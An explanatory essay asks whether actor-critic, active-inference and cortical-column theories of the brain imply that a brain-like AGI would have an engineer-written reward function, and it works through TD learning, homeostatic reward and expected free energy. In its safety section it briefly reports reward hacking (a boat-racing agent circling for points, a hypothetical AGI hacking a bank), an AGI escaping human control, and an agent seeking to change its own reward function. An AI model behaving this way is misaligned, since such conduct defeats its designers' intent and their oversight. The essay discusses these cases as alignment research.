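# Do rival theories of the brain all imply that a brain-like AI would have an engineer-written reward function?

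## The inference from an innate reward system to an engineer-written one

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (brain-like AGI) is a hypothetical AI that would have the general abilities of people and use the same main principles of learning and cognition as the human brain. Its builders might copy those principles from the brain or discover them independently. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues that the human brain contains an innate system that makes pain bad and makes eating good when a person is hungry. In his view, the builders of a brain-like AGI would have to supply some counterpart to this system. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of fifteen posts that he has revised through 2026, Byrnes writes that future programmers "will likewise have a reward function slot in their source code", and that they can put whatever they want in it.

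Byrnes states the argument in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Other theorists describe the brain without giving reward a basic role, or hold that the part worth copying has no goals. If his conclusion also holds in their terms, it applies to brain-like machines much more generally than if it depends on one theory of the brain being right.

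### Reward function and world model

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what happens to an agent, and the agent is trained to increase that number. The biologists Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, give the example of AlphaZero, a chess program whose reward function checks for checkmate and returns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. AlphaZero learned all its strategies under that rule.

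A world model is what a system has learned about how its surroundings, its body and its own actions behave. A chess player's world model includes how opponents tend to reply to a move and which kinds of position tend to collapse. This knowledge is just as useful to a player who wants to lose every game as to one who wants to win. A brain-like AGI's world model would cover far more than chess, and the dispute is over what, if anything, would play the role that +1 for a win and −1 for a loss play in chess.

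### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch. In *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain*, the second post of the series, he applies the term to any part whose early output is no more useful to the animal than random output, and which becomes useful only by learning during the animal's life. A neural network with random starting weights learns from scratch, and so does a blank flash drive. Byrnes includes the cortex, the striatum (a set of structures beneath the cortex) and the cerebellum, defined broadly enough to cover the hippocampus and the amygdala. He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem. The cortex and striatum make up about 80 per cent of the human brain by volume, and the cerebellum about 10 per cent. The rest, under a tenth of the brain, is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Byrnes calls it the Steering Subsystem and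 holds that it is active and useful from birth.

The division between learned and innate is not strict. The Learning Subsystem has innate learning rules and innate large-scale wiring. Byrnes doubts that the cortex runs 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places, but he would still say that it learned from scratch if it did. The Steering Subsystem also changes with experience. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive after it wins several fights in a row. Byrnes treats this as something like a counter in a computer program, with perhaps a single adjustable value, and so too simple to hold a model of the world.

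Byrnes describes the contents of the Steering Subsystem with the software term "business logic", meaning code that implements particular real-world requirements, such as which document a company must attach to a tax filing in Texas. *Two Subsystems: Learning & Steering*, the third post, lists some of the genome's equivalents, such as goosebumps in the cold, the muscle contractions for vomiting, and a routine for undernourishment that produces hunger, reduces fertility and starts rewarding the cortex for getting food. Innate reward, also called "innate drive" or "primary reward", is reward that genetically specified circuits compute. Byrnes thinks it largely explains why a human cortex learns human things and a squirrel cortex learns squirrel things, although the two run roughly similar algorithms. In an example he admits is oversimplified, a human brainstem might reward high social status,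 while a squirrel's might reward burying nuts in autumn.

Byrnes uses an example about mice to explain why innate reward should sit outside the learned part of the brain. An expanding dark blob high in a mouse's field of view often means an incoming bird, and the mouse does well to run at once. The genome could not build that reaction into the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns during life and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent dark blobs, or whether any will. The mouse therefore has a second visual system in its brainstem, where a fixed detector connects to a fixed escape circuit. The same problem applies to reward. Natural selection favours having many descendants, but the genome cannot attach reward to the concept of descendants, because it cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent that concept. Innate reward has to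 depend on cues that innate circuits can recognise unaided.

An innate drive therefore differs from a goal in the everyday sense. Nothing in the hypothalamus represents debt, yet people want to get out of debt. Byrnes holds that such explicit goals arise when innate drives interact with learned content. Whoever writes a reward function would thus influence the finished system's goals without writing those goals down.

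### The inference in five steps

With the two subsystems in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Brains learn most of what they know.
2. What they come to want depends on innate reward.
3. The innate part is separate from the learned part.
4. A brain-like AGI would keep this arrangement.
5. Its programmers would therefore have a reward function to write.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about neuroscience, and findings about brains could overturn them. Steps 4 and 5 are engineering claims about what the builder of a machine would keep from the brain and what form that would take in code.

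Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain learns from scratch (step 1), and Byrnes suspects that most have never considered the question. He expects opposition to the learning-from-scratch hypothesis from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. He finds studies of newborns hard to interpret as a test, since even a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. He is confident in the hypothesis mostly because assuming it has helped him explain many facts. This is a fair reason for him to keep working with it, but a weaker reason for others to accept it.

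In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his announcement of the 2026 revision, Byrnes gives several arguments that wants depend on innate reward (step 2). If a programmer set the reward function of MuZero, a game-playing program, to always return zero, the program would produce random outputs forever and never develop a goal such as fighting for justice. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting, sociability and aggression. Finally, a cortex that only learned to predict its sensory inputs would know what is the case, but Byrnes follows David Hume in holding that no amount of such knowledge yields an "ought".

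The MuZero example shows only that a reinforcement learner needs a reward, and the rival theories disagree about whether the brain is a reinforcement learner. The rodent findings are better evidence because they do not depend on reinforcement-learning terms. They show that the hypothalamus drives certain social behaviours, but not whether every human motive starts there.

Chen and Macosko offer cellular evidence that the innate part of the brain is separate from the learned part (step 3). Atlases of the whole mouse brain have identified thousands of molecularly distinct populations of cells. Deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety, while the cortex, striatum and cerebellum largely repeat the same types. Chen and Macosko infer that the brain combines a general-purpose learner, which grows by replication, with a collection of purpose-built innate circuits,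 which they describe as a high-dimensional biological "reward function". Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and they credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, so their interpretation does not independently confirm his, although the atlas data are independent. The same variety of cells would also appear if the deep structures held mostly reflexes. One of the paper's own examples is swallowing, which requires dozens of head muscles to act in precise sequence but need not train the cortex. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details".

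Whether a brain-like AGI would keep the arrangement (step 4) depends partly on how "brain-like" is defined. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes predicts that the safety-relevant aspects of such a system would have much in common with actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one component learns to predict reward and another learns which actions do better than predicted. If "brain-like" is defined to include that resemblance, the conclusion is true by definition. Under the broader definition, a system is brain-like if it shares the brain's main principles, and someone then has to show that the division between learning and steering is one of them. According to the Asterisk essay, any brain-like AGI would need at least a simple steering subsystem. Byrnes agrees and thinks the minimum could be small, perhaps a curiosity drive early in training and a drive to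 attend to human language, for which a rough sound classifier would be enough.

The final step is the claim that engineers would write the machine's reward function by hand. Evolution produced the human reward function without an author, and the first four steps do not by themselves establish this claim.

### Why the answer matters for safety

If a brain-like AI has a slot for a reward function, designers can fill it with drives that no animal has ever had. Byrnes imagines a machine-learning researcher who has to build an AI that increases a bank balance. The researcher would almost certainly write a reward function that refers to the bank balance, and Byrnes expects this to work for a while, until the system becomes competent enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website. Chen and Macosko cite a small real case of the same failure, in which an AI playing a boat-racing game discovered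 that it could score higher by circling endlessly to collect power-ups than by finishing the race. Byrnes fears that the same failure in a far more capable system could produce an AGI that is callously indifferent to human welfare and tries to escape human control.

Good intentions would not be enough to prevent this, because the programmer would face the same problem that arises for the genome. A designer who wants an AGI to try to cure Alzheimer's disease has to refer to that concept, which lies somewhere inside an enormous, unlabeled learned structure and may not exist early in training. Byrnes says that nobody knows what code would avoid the indifferent outcome. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he complains that researchers who work between neuroscience and AI study how reward updates the learned parts of the brain and almost entirely ignore the reward function itself.

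Byrnes's proposed field of research makes sense only if the inference holds. If a brain-like AGI had no engineer-written reward function, designers would need to find out where else its aims came from and whether they could influence them. The argument is also limited to brain-like AGI. He does not expect today's large language models to scale to true general intelligence, and the Asterisk essay concedes that if they do, his model of the brain is of little use to AI safety.

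### Four questions to put to each theory

A theory of the brain may support part of the inference and undermine the rest. Four questions pull the parts apart:

- Specified: must something other than learning about the world fix at least some of the goal content?
- Separable: can the goal content change while the world model stays as it is?
- Scalar signal: does the goal content act as a single number that trains the system?
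- Authored: would engineers write the goal content directly?

For AlphaZero the answer to all four is yes, but other designs get mixed answers. Many developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which, as Chen and Macosko describe it, a reward model inferred from people's preference judgments is used to fine-tune an already trained network. The fine-tuning uses a reward signal, but no engineer wrote the rule that produces it. A system could also have an authored goal and no training signal. A commenter on *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* asks why engineers who could express a motivation perfectly in code would keep a reward function at all, when they could delete the reinforcement learning and put the motivation straight into the part of the system that makes plans. One can also imagine a brain in which evolution built the knowledge of snakes and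 the fear of snakes as one structure. Its goal content would be specified, but nobody could alter the fear without altering the knowledge.

Even Byrnes's own theory only partly supports the idea of a single scalar reward signal. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, he points out that the part of a young songbird's brain that chooses the notes and the part that decides whether to practise or look for food do not need the same reward. According to the Asterisk essay, he expects perhaps hundreds or thousands of training signals, only one of which concerns how rewarding a thought is overall. In the computer science paper *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough*, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) note that an animal has to balance conflicting drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. They expect that an artificial agent will likewise have to weigh several factors once it leaves a tightly constrained task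 such as Go.

"The theory preserves the inference" can therefore be a weaker or stronger claim. The weakest version is that goals need some source besides learning about the world. A stronger version adds that this source is a distinct component, so designers have something definite to choose. Byrnes's phrase about a slot in the source code suggests the strongest version, in which a reward signal trains the system and an engineer writes the rule for that signal. The distinct component matters more for safety than the reward signal does, because an engineer who wrote a bad preference directly into a planner would face much the same problem as one who wrote a bad reward function.

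### Three families of theory

Byrnes's argument is based on actor-critic theories, in which innate reward trains the rest of the brain. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference treats perception and action as two ways of reducing the mismatch between an agent and its own model. The agent's wants therefore take the form of a probability distribution over outcomes that it acts to bring about. In cortical-column theories, best known through the engineer and neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, the neocortex consists of many thousands of copies of a small modelling unit, and the model of the world that they learn has no goals of its own.

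## Actor-critic theories, in which an innate reward trains the learning system

Byrnes builds his inference on actor-critic theories, in which one component, the critic, predicts reward and another, the actor, learns to repeat whatever turns out better than predicted. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought the underlying mathematics into psychology and biology in the early 1980s, drawing on data about how animals learn to anticipate food. In the 1990s, neuroscientists noticed that the firing of certain cells in the monkey midbrain closely resembles the central quantity in those equations.

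### Temporal-difference learning

A rat in a maze may reach a dead end many steps after taking a wrong turn, and it has to work out which turn was the mistake. It could remember every step and work this out after the run, but that would take a lot of memory. Temporal-difference learning lets it learn during the run, by comparing each prediction of future reward with the next one.

The critic gives every situation *s* a value V(s), which is its estimate of the total reward still to come. Suppose the agent moves from *s* to a new situation *s′* and receives a reward r on the way. If the estimate was right, V(s) should equal r plus the value of the new situation, multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The temporal-difference error measures how far the estimate was off:

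δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The critic then adds a fraction of δ, called the learning rate, to V(s).

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice follows. The juice gives a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.1, all values start at zero, and γ is 1 for simplicity. Nothing before the light predicts it, so the waiting period keeps a value of zero, and so does the period after the juice. On the first trial, the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the value of the light to 0.1. On the second trial, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the value rises to 0.19. Each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the light's value and 1, so after fifty trials the value is 0.995.

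| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Third | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.271 |
| After full learning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After full learning, no juice | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |

With learning, the error moves from the juice to the light. Once the agent is trained, the juice produces no error because the agent already expects it, but the light produces an error of 1 because it takes the agent from a situation worth 0 to one worth 1. If the juice then fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

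Value can spread to earlier cues in the same way. If a tone begins to precede the light, the light's arrival produces a positive error, and the tone gains value even though juice never directly follows it. But a sound that starts to accompany the light gains no value, because the juice no longer causes an error to learn from. Psychologists had already observed this second effect in rats and named it blocking.

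The actor also learns from δ. A positive δ after a turn in the maze means the rat's prospects are better than the critic predicted, so the actor becomes more likely to take that turn again.

### The dopamine recordings

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compares this model with recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. These neurons lie in two midbrain regions, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and send axons to areas including the striatum and the frontal cortex. Earlier experiments had linked dopamine to reward. Rats press a bar to stimulate dopamine pathways through an implanted electrode, often in preference to food, and animals learn more slowly to press for a food pellet when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors.

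In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a light came on to get juice. At first, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell well below its resting rate when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light. In further experiments, juice that came half a second early or late brought the burst back.

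These results match the table closely. The dip is the most informative, because a cell that only detected juice would not change its firing when nothing happened. But the match has limits. Dopamine neurons also respond to novel objects the first few times they appear. They do not show the same bursts in response to a puff of air on the hand or salt water in the mouth, so the signal seems to carry information about rewards but not punishments. The model also requires the brain to keep track of each moment since the light came on, and Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how it might do so. Later theorists have given other accounts of what dopamine signals.

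The recordings do not show where r comes from, which is the point that matters most for Byrnes. In the model, r is an input. Schultz and colleagues list access to a measure of reward among the things a neural system would need to compute δ, but they do not identify the circuit that supplies it or explain why juice counts as a reward. The same bursts and dips could appear whether r came from an innate circuit in the hypothalamus or from something the cortex had learned. They are more definite about machines, writing that "design goals" determine the equivalent of rewards and punishments in engineered systems. This is close to the last step of Byrnes's inference, but they offer it as a description of engineering practice and do not derive it from the monkey recordings.

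### Byrnes's account of cortex, striatum and brainstem

Byrnes proposes an explanation of where r comes from as part of a larger account of motivation. He presents the details as his current beliefs, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

In his account, the cortex contains the world model and generates thoughts, which include plans, memories and imagined scenes. The world model learns by predicting sensory input and is corrected when a prediction is wrong. These errors depend on what happens, regardless of whether it is good, so the cortex can learn about the world without reward. The errors also limit what a person can think. Someone can imagine a cat on the desk, but cannot see one there by wishing for it. Reinforcement learning then selects among the thoughts that the world model allows.

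The critic is mainly in the striatum. Byrnes describes a large set of predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, there and in neighbouring areas. Each learns to predict one signal from the hypothalamus and brainstem, such as the signal for goosebumps, tears or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. One predicts valence, meaning how good or bad the current thought is overall. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with their own information about pain, hunger and taste to set the actual valence. A thought with positive valence persists and can control behaviour, while a thought with negative valence gives way to another.

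Byrnes illustrates the process with a person who is downstairs, feels cold and thinks of putting on a sweater. Nothing good happens during the thirty-second walk upstairs to get it, so the brainstem has no evidence of its own and uses the striatum's estimate that the plan is good. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits that respond to warmth and touch override the estimate, and the difference between the estimate and the outcome trains the striatum. The next time the person is cold, the striatum assigns a more accurate value to the thought of the sweater.

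Byrnes's account differs from textbook reinforcement learning. He thinks the critic predicts something close to the next override rather than the sum of all future rewards. He points out that a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds does not seem twice as bad as one that hurts for twenty. In textbooks, reward usually depends only on situations and actions, but in his account it also depends on what the animal is thinking. He accepts that the brain probably would not count as an actor-critic system on a narrow textbook definition. These differences do little to weaken the inference to an engineer-written reward function, because every version still has an innate source of correction.

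Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* cites evidence from other animals for parts of this picture. Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for associative learning. This would suit a brain that trains many separate predictors. Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and then practise their own thousands of times, and their dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes closer to the memory or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The birds' brains clearly compute reward in an elaborate way, but the computation uses a learned memory, so the innate part of the brain cannot by itself determine what is rewarded in this case.

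### Why innate circuits need their own senses

Byrnes argues that a mouse's innate escape reaction relies on a detector in the brainstem because the genome cannot specify which cortical neurons will store a learned concept.

In this theory, innate circuits need their own sensory processing. Visual signals go both to the visual cortex and to the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain. Taste signals go both to the gustatory cortex and to a nucleus in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. In *The Accidental Mind*, the neuroscientist David Linden treats such duplication as a central example of evolution's clumsy design. Byrnes replies in *Two Subsystems* that the two systems do different jobs. Innate detectors handle cues that matter in every generation, such as the taste of nutritious food or the sound of screaming, while the cortex learns patterns that could not be specified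 in the genome, such as the smell of one particular tree. He would include both kinds of processing in an AGI. He also points to fruit flies, whose ancestors separated from ours about 700 million years ago. Their odour signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn.

Double processing fits the argument but is only modest evidence for it. A brain that had kept an old visual system while evolving a new one would look much the same. A quick, crude detector would also help an animal escape predators even if evolution had wired the whole visual cortex in advance, because the superior colliculus can trigger a reaction before the cortex finishes processing the scene. The argument's logic is stronger than its anatomical support, but it depends on learning from scratch. If evolution had reserved a fixed patch of cortex for snakes, the genome could connect that patch to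 fear.

The other conclusion is that something has to link innate responses to learned concepts after the concepts exist. Asterisk gives the example of a researcher who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The brainstem has no detector for scientists. Byrnes proposes that a predictor in the striatum receives input from many cortical neurons and learns to predict an innate response. It strengthens the inputs that improve its predictions and weakens the rest, so the genome doesn't have to specify which neurons store the concept.

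Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. He suggests that a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe. In a baby, tickling or peekaboo is enough to trigger it. A predictor then learns which more complex situations lead to the same response, and an adult ends up laughing at a joke. According to Asterisk, researchers have found such circuits in experiments on tickled rats, but Byrnes's proposals about particular social instincts are still incomplete.

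An AGI designer could use the same method. The reward function would respond to a crude cue that code can detect, and training would link that cue to concepts that did not exist when the designer wrote the function. But the designer could not predict with certainty which concepts those would be.

### Reward as a return to bodily set points

Most theories of this type say little about why food is rewarding in the first place, as *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) points out. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a formula for it. They describe the state of the body as a list H of variables such as glucose level and temperature, each with a set point, or ideal value, h*. The "drive" D measures how far the body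 is from all its set points together:

D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m control how steeply the drive grows. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of its distance from the set point. An animal that is 3 units short of glucose and eats 1 unit goes from a drive of 9 to a drive of 4, for a reward of 5. The same food gives a reward of 1 to an animal that is 1 unit short, and −1 to an animal already at its set point. The formula also reduces the reward for relieving a weak need when another need is strong. Relieving 1 unit of thirst gives a reward of 1 to an animal that is not hungry, but only about 0.06 to one that is 3 units short of glucose.

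Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as stable as possible, provided that it discounts the future. The reason is easy to see when time runs in steps. If rₜ is the reward at step t, adding up the discounted rewards gives

Σ γᵗrₜ = D(H₀) − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹D(Hₜ)

where the first sum starts at t = 0 and the second at t = 1. The starting drive D(H₀) is fixed, so the only way to get more reward is to reduce the discounted total of later deviations. If γ is 1, the reductions and increases cancel, and only the first and last states of the body matter. An animal that did not discount would have no reason to avoid a dangerous deviation that it could reverse later.

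The model can reproduce behaviour that prepares for a need before it arises. In one experiment, experimenters gave animals a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue alone, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that could either start a warming response at the cue or do nothing. The agents learned to start the response because it reduced the total deviation that followed.

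Another experiment suggests that animals estimate the benefit of a drink from its taste. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water. The experimenters then disabled the key and offered another, which delivered water to the mouths of one group and directly to the stomachs of the other. The water relieved thirst in both groups, but only the group that received it by mouth learned to use the new key. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain computes reward from an estimate of the drink's benefit, based on taste and other sensations in the mouth. This would also explain the appeal of saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. Their conclusion fits Byrnes's view that innate reward depends on cues that innate circuits can detect. But Keramati and Gutkin allow that either evolution or earlier learning could supply the estimate. If learning does, part of the reward calculation lies outside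 the innate circuits.

These simulations show that the formula can account for known results, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. To explain why people overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin had to add a separate term that rewards such food regardless of need.

At least for food, an innate system that monitors the body influences the reward signal. Hunger-responsive neurons in the lateral hypothalamus excite dopamine neurons, and hormones that indicate energy reserves, such as leptin and insulin, act on dopamine neurons directly. It is less clear what the set point would be for friendship or curiosity. But at least one social need may work in a similar way, since Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus through which isolation produces an unpleasant state and motivates the animal to seek company.

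Keramati and Gutkin's theory is the actor-critic theory closest to active inference. They suggest treating the drive D(H) as a measure of how improbable a bodily state H is for a member of the species, with p(H) proportional to e^(−D(H)). A body temperature far from the set point is then both highly aversive and highly improbable, and a reward is an increase in the log-probability of the animal's internal state. They treat the set points and exponents as tuned by evolution. But they keep reward as a separate signal that the learning system depends on, whereas they note that reward is redundant in Friston's theory.

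### The reward function and the agent's goals

In the juice example, the designer specifies only that juice is worth 1, but the agent also comes to value the light. If a tone had preceded the juice instead, the same reward function would have made the agent value the tone. The learned value can also outlast the reward. If the juice stopped for good, the value of the light would fall by a tenth on each trial and would still be about 0.35 after ten trials.

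Human goals are much less directly connected to innate reward. Byrnes considers a hunger striker who wants both to eat and to win freedom, and he traces both desires to innate drives. An explanation of why the striker cares about freedom, and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills, will mention something else the striker cares about. Byrnes argues that this chain of explanations has to end in something that simply feels good or bad. His argument makes it plausible that the chain ends somewhere, but it does not show that it always ends in an innate drive. Byrnes admits that the drive behind a desire for freedom is much less obvious than hunger.

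Designers of a brain-like AGI would therefore choose its reward function but not its goals. In the *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes says they would have to get the training environment and other design choices right, as well as the reward function. An agent might also come to want a different reward function. Byrnes describes a person who thinks of having surgery to alter his own hypothalamus. The hypothalamus and brainstem evaluate that thought like any other, and they won't necessarily give it a negative valence.

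### How the theory answers the four questions

The clearest implication of actor-critic theories is that something other than learning about the world must specify part of the goal content. If r were zero on every trial, the light in the juice example would never gain value, and MuZero would likewise never develop a goal.

The goal content is also largely separable from the world model, because sensory error trains one and reward trains the other. An animal that has learned to dislike a cue for very salty water can find the cue attractive once it is short of salt, without any change in what it knows about the cue. Byrnes explains this as the brainstem combining a prediction of salt with the body's need for it, and overriding the striatum's learned guess. He also describes high-functioning sociopaths he has known, who understood the world perfectly well but seemed to lack some of the usual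 social drives. This evidence is anecdotal, but it matches what the theory predicts. The separation is incomplete, because the critic has to relearn many of its values after the reward function changes, and the songbird's reward depends on a memory.

The goal content acts partly through the error δ, a single number that trains both actor and critic. Schultz and colleagues warned that an agent learning only from this number might approach food when it was thirsty. They expected realistic behaviour to require further signals about the type of reward. Byrnes's large set of predictors meets that requirement, and valence is the one signal that ranks thoughts overall.

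It is harder to settle whether engineers would write the goal content directly. They can do so. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) describes artificial agents whose reward comes from regulating an internal state. But the equations work with any source of r, including a model trained on human judgments or a rule found by an automated search. Actor-critic theories imply that a brain-like AGI would need a reward function and that its builders would be responsible for supplying one. The further claim that they would write it by hand is a prediction about how engineers will work. Byrnes expects the reward function to lack human social instincts unless someone works out how those instincts operate and persuades developers to include them.

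## Active inference, in which preferences are part of what the agent predicts

Keramati and Gutkin noted that reward is redundant in Karl Friston's theory of active inference. In that theory, a thirsty animal predicts that its body will have enough water and drinks to make the prediction come true. No reward signal has to teach it that water is good. If the brain works this way, the builders of a brain-like AGI might have no reward function to write, and what they would have to write instead matters.

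### Predictive processing, the free energy principle and active inference

People often use these three names interchangeably. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) complain in *A tale of two densities* that this confusion has led other theorists to misrepresent active inference.

Predictive processing is a claim about how brains handle sensory input. In its best-known version, predictive coding, higher levels of the cortex send predictions to lower levels, and the lower levels send back the errors. The brain revises its estimate of what is causing the input until the errors are small. Researchers can test this hypothesis by looking for neurons that carry the errors. But *Allostatic Self-efficacy* points out that predictive coding covers only perception and does not explain how an animal selects its actions. For example, it does not explain why an animal that predicts a fall in its body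 temperature would act to prevent it.

The free energy principle is a piece of mathematics about things that persist. Free energy here is a quantity from statistics. Anything that keeps its form over time stays within a limited range of states, and the principle implies that one can describe its inner workings as if they were inferring the causes of its sensory input. Friston explains in *The Physics of ‘As If’* that "as if" refers to a mathematical equivalence. He compares it to an astronomer's description of the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, which is exact at the astronomer's scale. A mathematician might find an error in the proof of such an equivalence, and an experimenter might show that some system does not meet its assumptions, but no brain recording could refute the equivalence itself. Experiments can test more specific proposals about what neurons do, such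 as predictive coding.

Active inference is a theory of how agents choose. *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2024) describes it as predictive coding extended to action and later to planning.

Of the three, active inference bears most directly on goals, because it specifies where preferences enter the calculation that selects a plan. Predictive coding is compatible with any goals or none. The free energy principle implies that a surviving creature will look as though it prefers the states in which creatures like it survive, but it doesn't specify which states those are or what in the brain represents them.

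### Perception and action as two ways to reduce a mismatch

An active inference agent has a generative model, a probabilistic account of how hidden states of the world produce its observations. The model specifies how likely each observation is in each state, how states change when the agent acts, and how likely each state was at the start. In this literature, a "belief" is a probability distribution, and the agent need not be aware of it.

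Suppose a monkey outside a storeroom knows that fruit is on either the left or the right shelf, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It notices a stronger smell from the left. Under its model, this observation has a probability of 0.8 if the fruit is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the fruit is on the left rises to 0.8. On this theory, perception consists of such inferences.

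With two shelves the calculation is easy, but a realistic model has far too many possible states to add up. The agent therefore works with an approximate belief Q(s) about the hidden state s, and adjusts it to reduce the variational free energy:

F = D_KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the agent's belief is from the correct probability distribution given the observation o. It is zero when the two are the same. The second term, called surprise, is large when the model gave the observation a low probability. If the monkey ignores the smell and keeps its belief at 0.5, F is about 0.92. If it updates to 0.8, the first term becomes zero and F falls to 0.69.

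The remaining 0.69 is the surprise of the smell itself, which the monkey cannot remove by changing its beliefs. It can only act so that its next observations are more probable under its model. Perception thus reduces free energy by changing beliefs to fit observations, while action does so by bringing about observations that fit the beliefs.

Pezzulo and colleagues apply the same idea to the body. In their account, the motor system sends out predictions of what the moving limb will feel like, not commands to the muscles, and reflexes move the limb until the predictions are correct. In the same way, the brain could predict a body temperature of about 37 °C, and autonomic reflexes such as shivering would bring it about.

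### How the agent scores a plan

Reflexes cannot fetch a sweater from upstairs. For that the agent has to compare plans, which the theory calls policies. It uses its model to predict what it would observe under each plan π, and gives each plan a score called expected free energy, where lower is better. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write the score in several equivalent ways, including this one:

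G(π) = D_KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C)] + E[H(P(o | s))]

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) calls the first term the risk. The risk is the distance between Q(o | π), the distribution of observations that the agent predicts if it follows the plan, and P(o | C), the distribution that it prefers, called the prior preference. C enters the score only through this term.

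In Byrnes's example of a person who is cold downstairs, suppose that C gives a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. If the person fetches the sweater, the model predicts exactly those probabilities, so the risk is zero. If the person stays put, the model predicts 0.1 for warm and 0.9 for cold, and the risk is

0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76

The person therefore fetches the sweater. A plan that guaranteed warmth would have a risk of about 0.11, slightly worse than the plan that matches C exactly. The agent aims to match its preferred distribution rather than make its favorite outcome as likely as possible.

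The second term is the ambiguity. For each state the agent might end up in, the entropy H measures how uncertain its observation would be even if it knew the state. E averages this over the states the agent expects to reach. In dim light, a monkey might get much the same hazy impression whichever shelf held the fruit, so a plan to look for the fruit in that light has high ambiguity. In good light, the monkey can see clearly which shelf holds the fruit, and the ambiguity is zero.

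The agent chooses each plan with probability proportional to e^(−G/β), where G is the plan's score and a lower β makes the agent more decisive. If β is 1 and the ambiguity is zero for both plans, the person chooses the sweater about 85 per cent of the time. If β is 0.5, this rises to 97 per cent.

This gives proponents a different explanation of the dopamine recordings. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that dopamine may signal precision, the agent's confidence in its plans, which corresponds to a low β. The burst that follows the light in the monkey experiments would then reflect the monkey's growing confidence about what to do next. Sajid and colleagues say that earlier active inference simulations reproduced midbrain dopamine activity. Both theories can therefore explain the best-known evidence for a reward prediction error, so that evidence can't be used to choose between them.

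### Why curiosity needs no added bonus

A reinforcement learner that only repeats what has paid off may never discover anything better. Designers often deal with this by making it act at random some of the time, or by adding a bonus to the reward for novel situations. In active inference, the drive to explore is already part of the score. A rearrangement of the formula makes this visible:

G(π) = −(information gain) − (expected log preference)

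The information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from its observations. The expected log preference is the average of ln P(o | C) over the observations it predicts. The two forms are equal because the risk contains the uncertainty of the predicted observations, with a minus sign. The information gain is that uncertainty minus the ambiguity, which is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the state.

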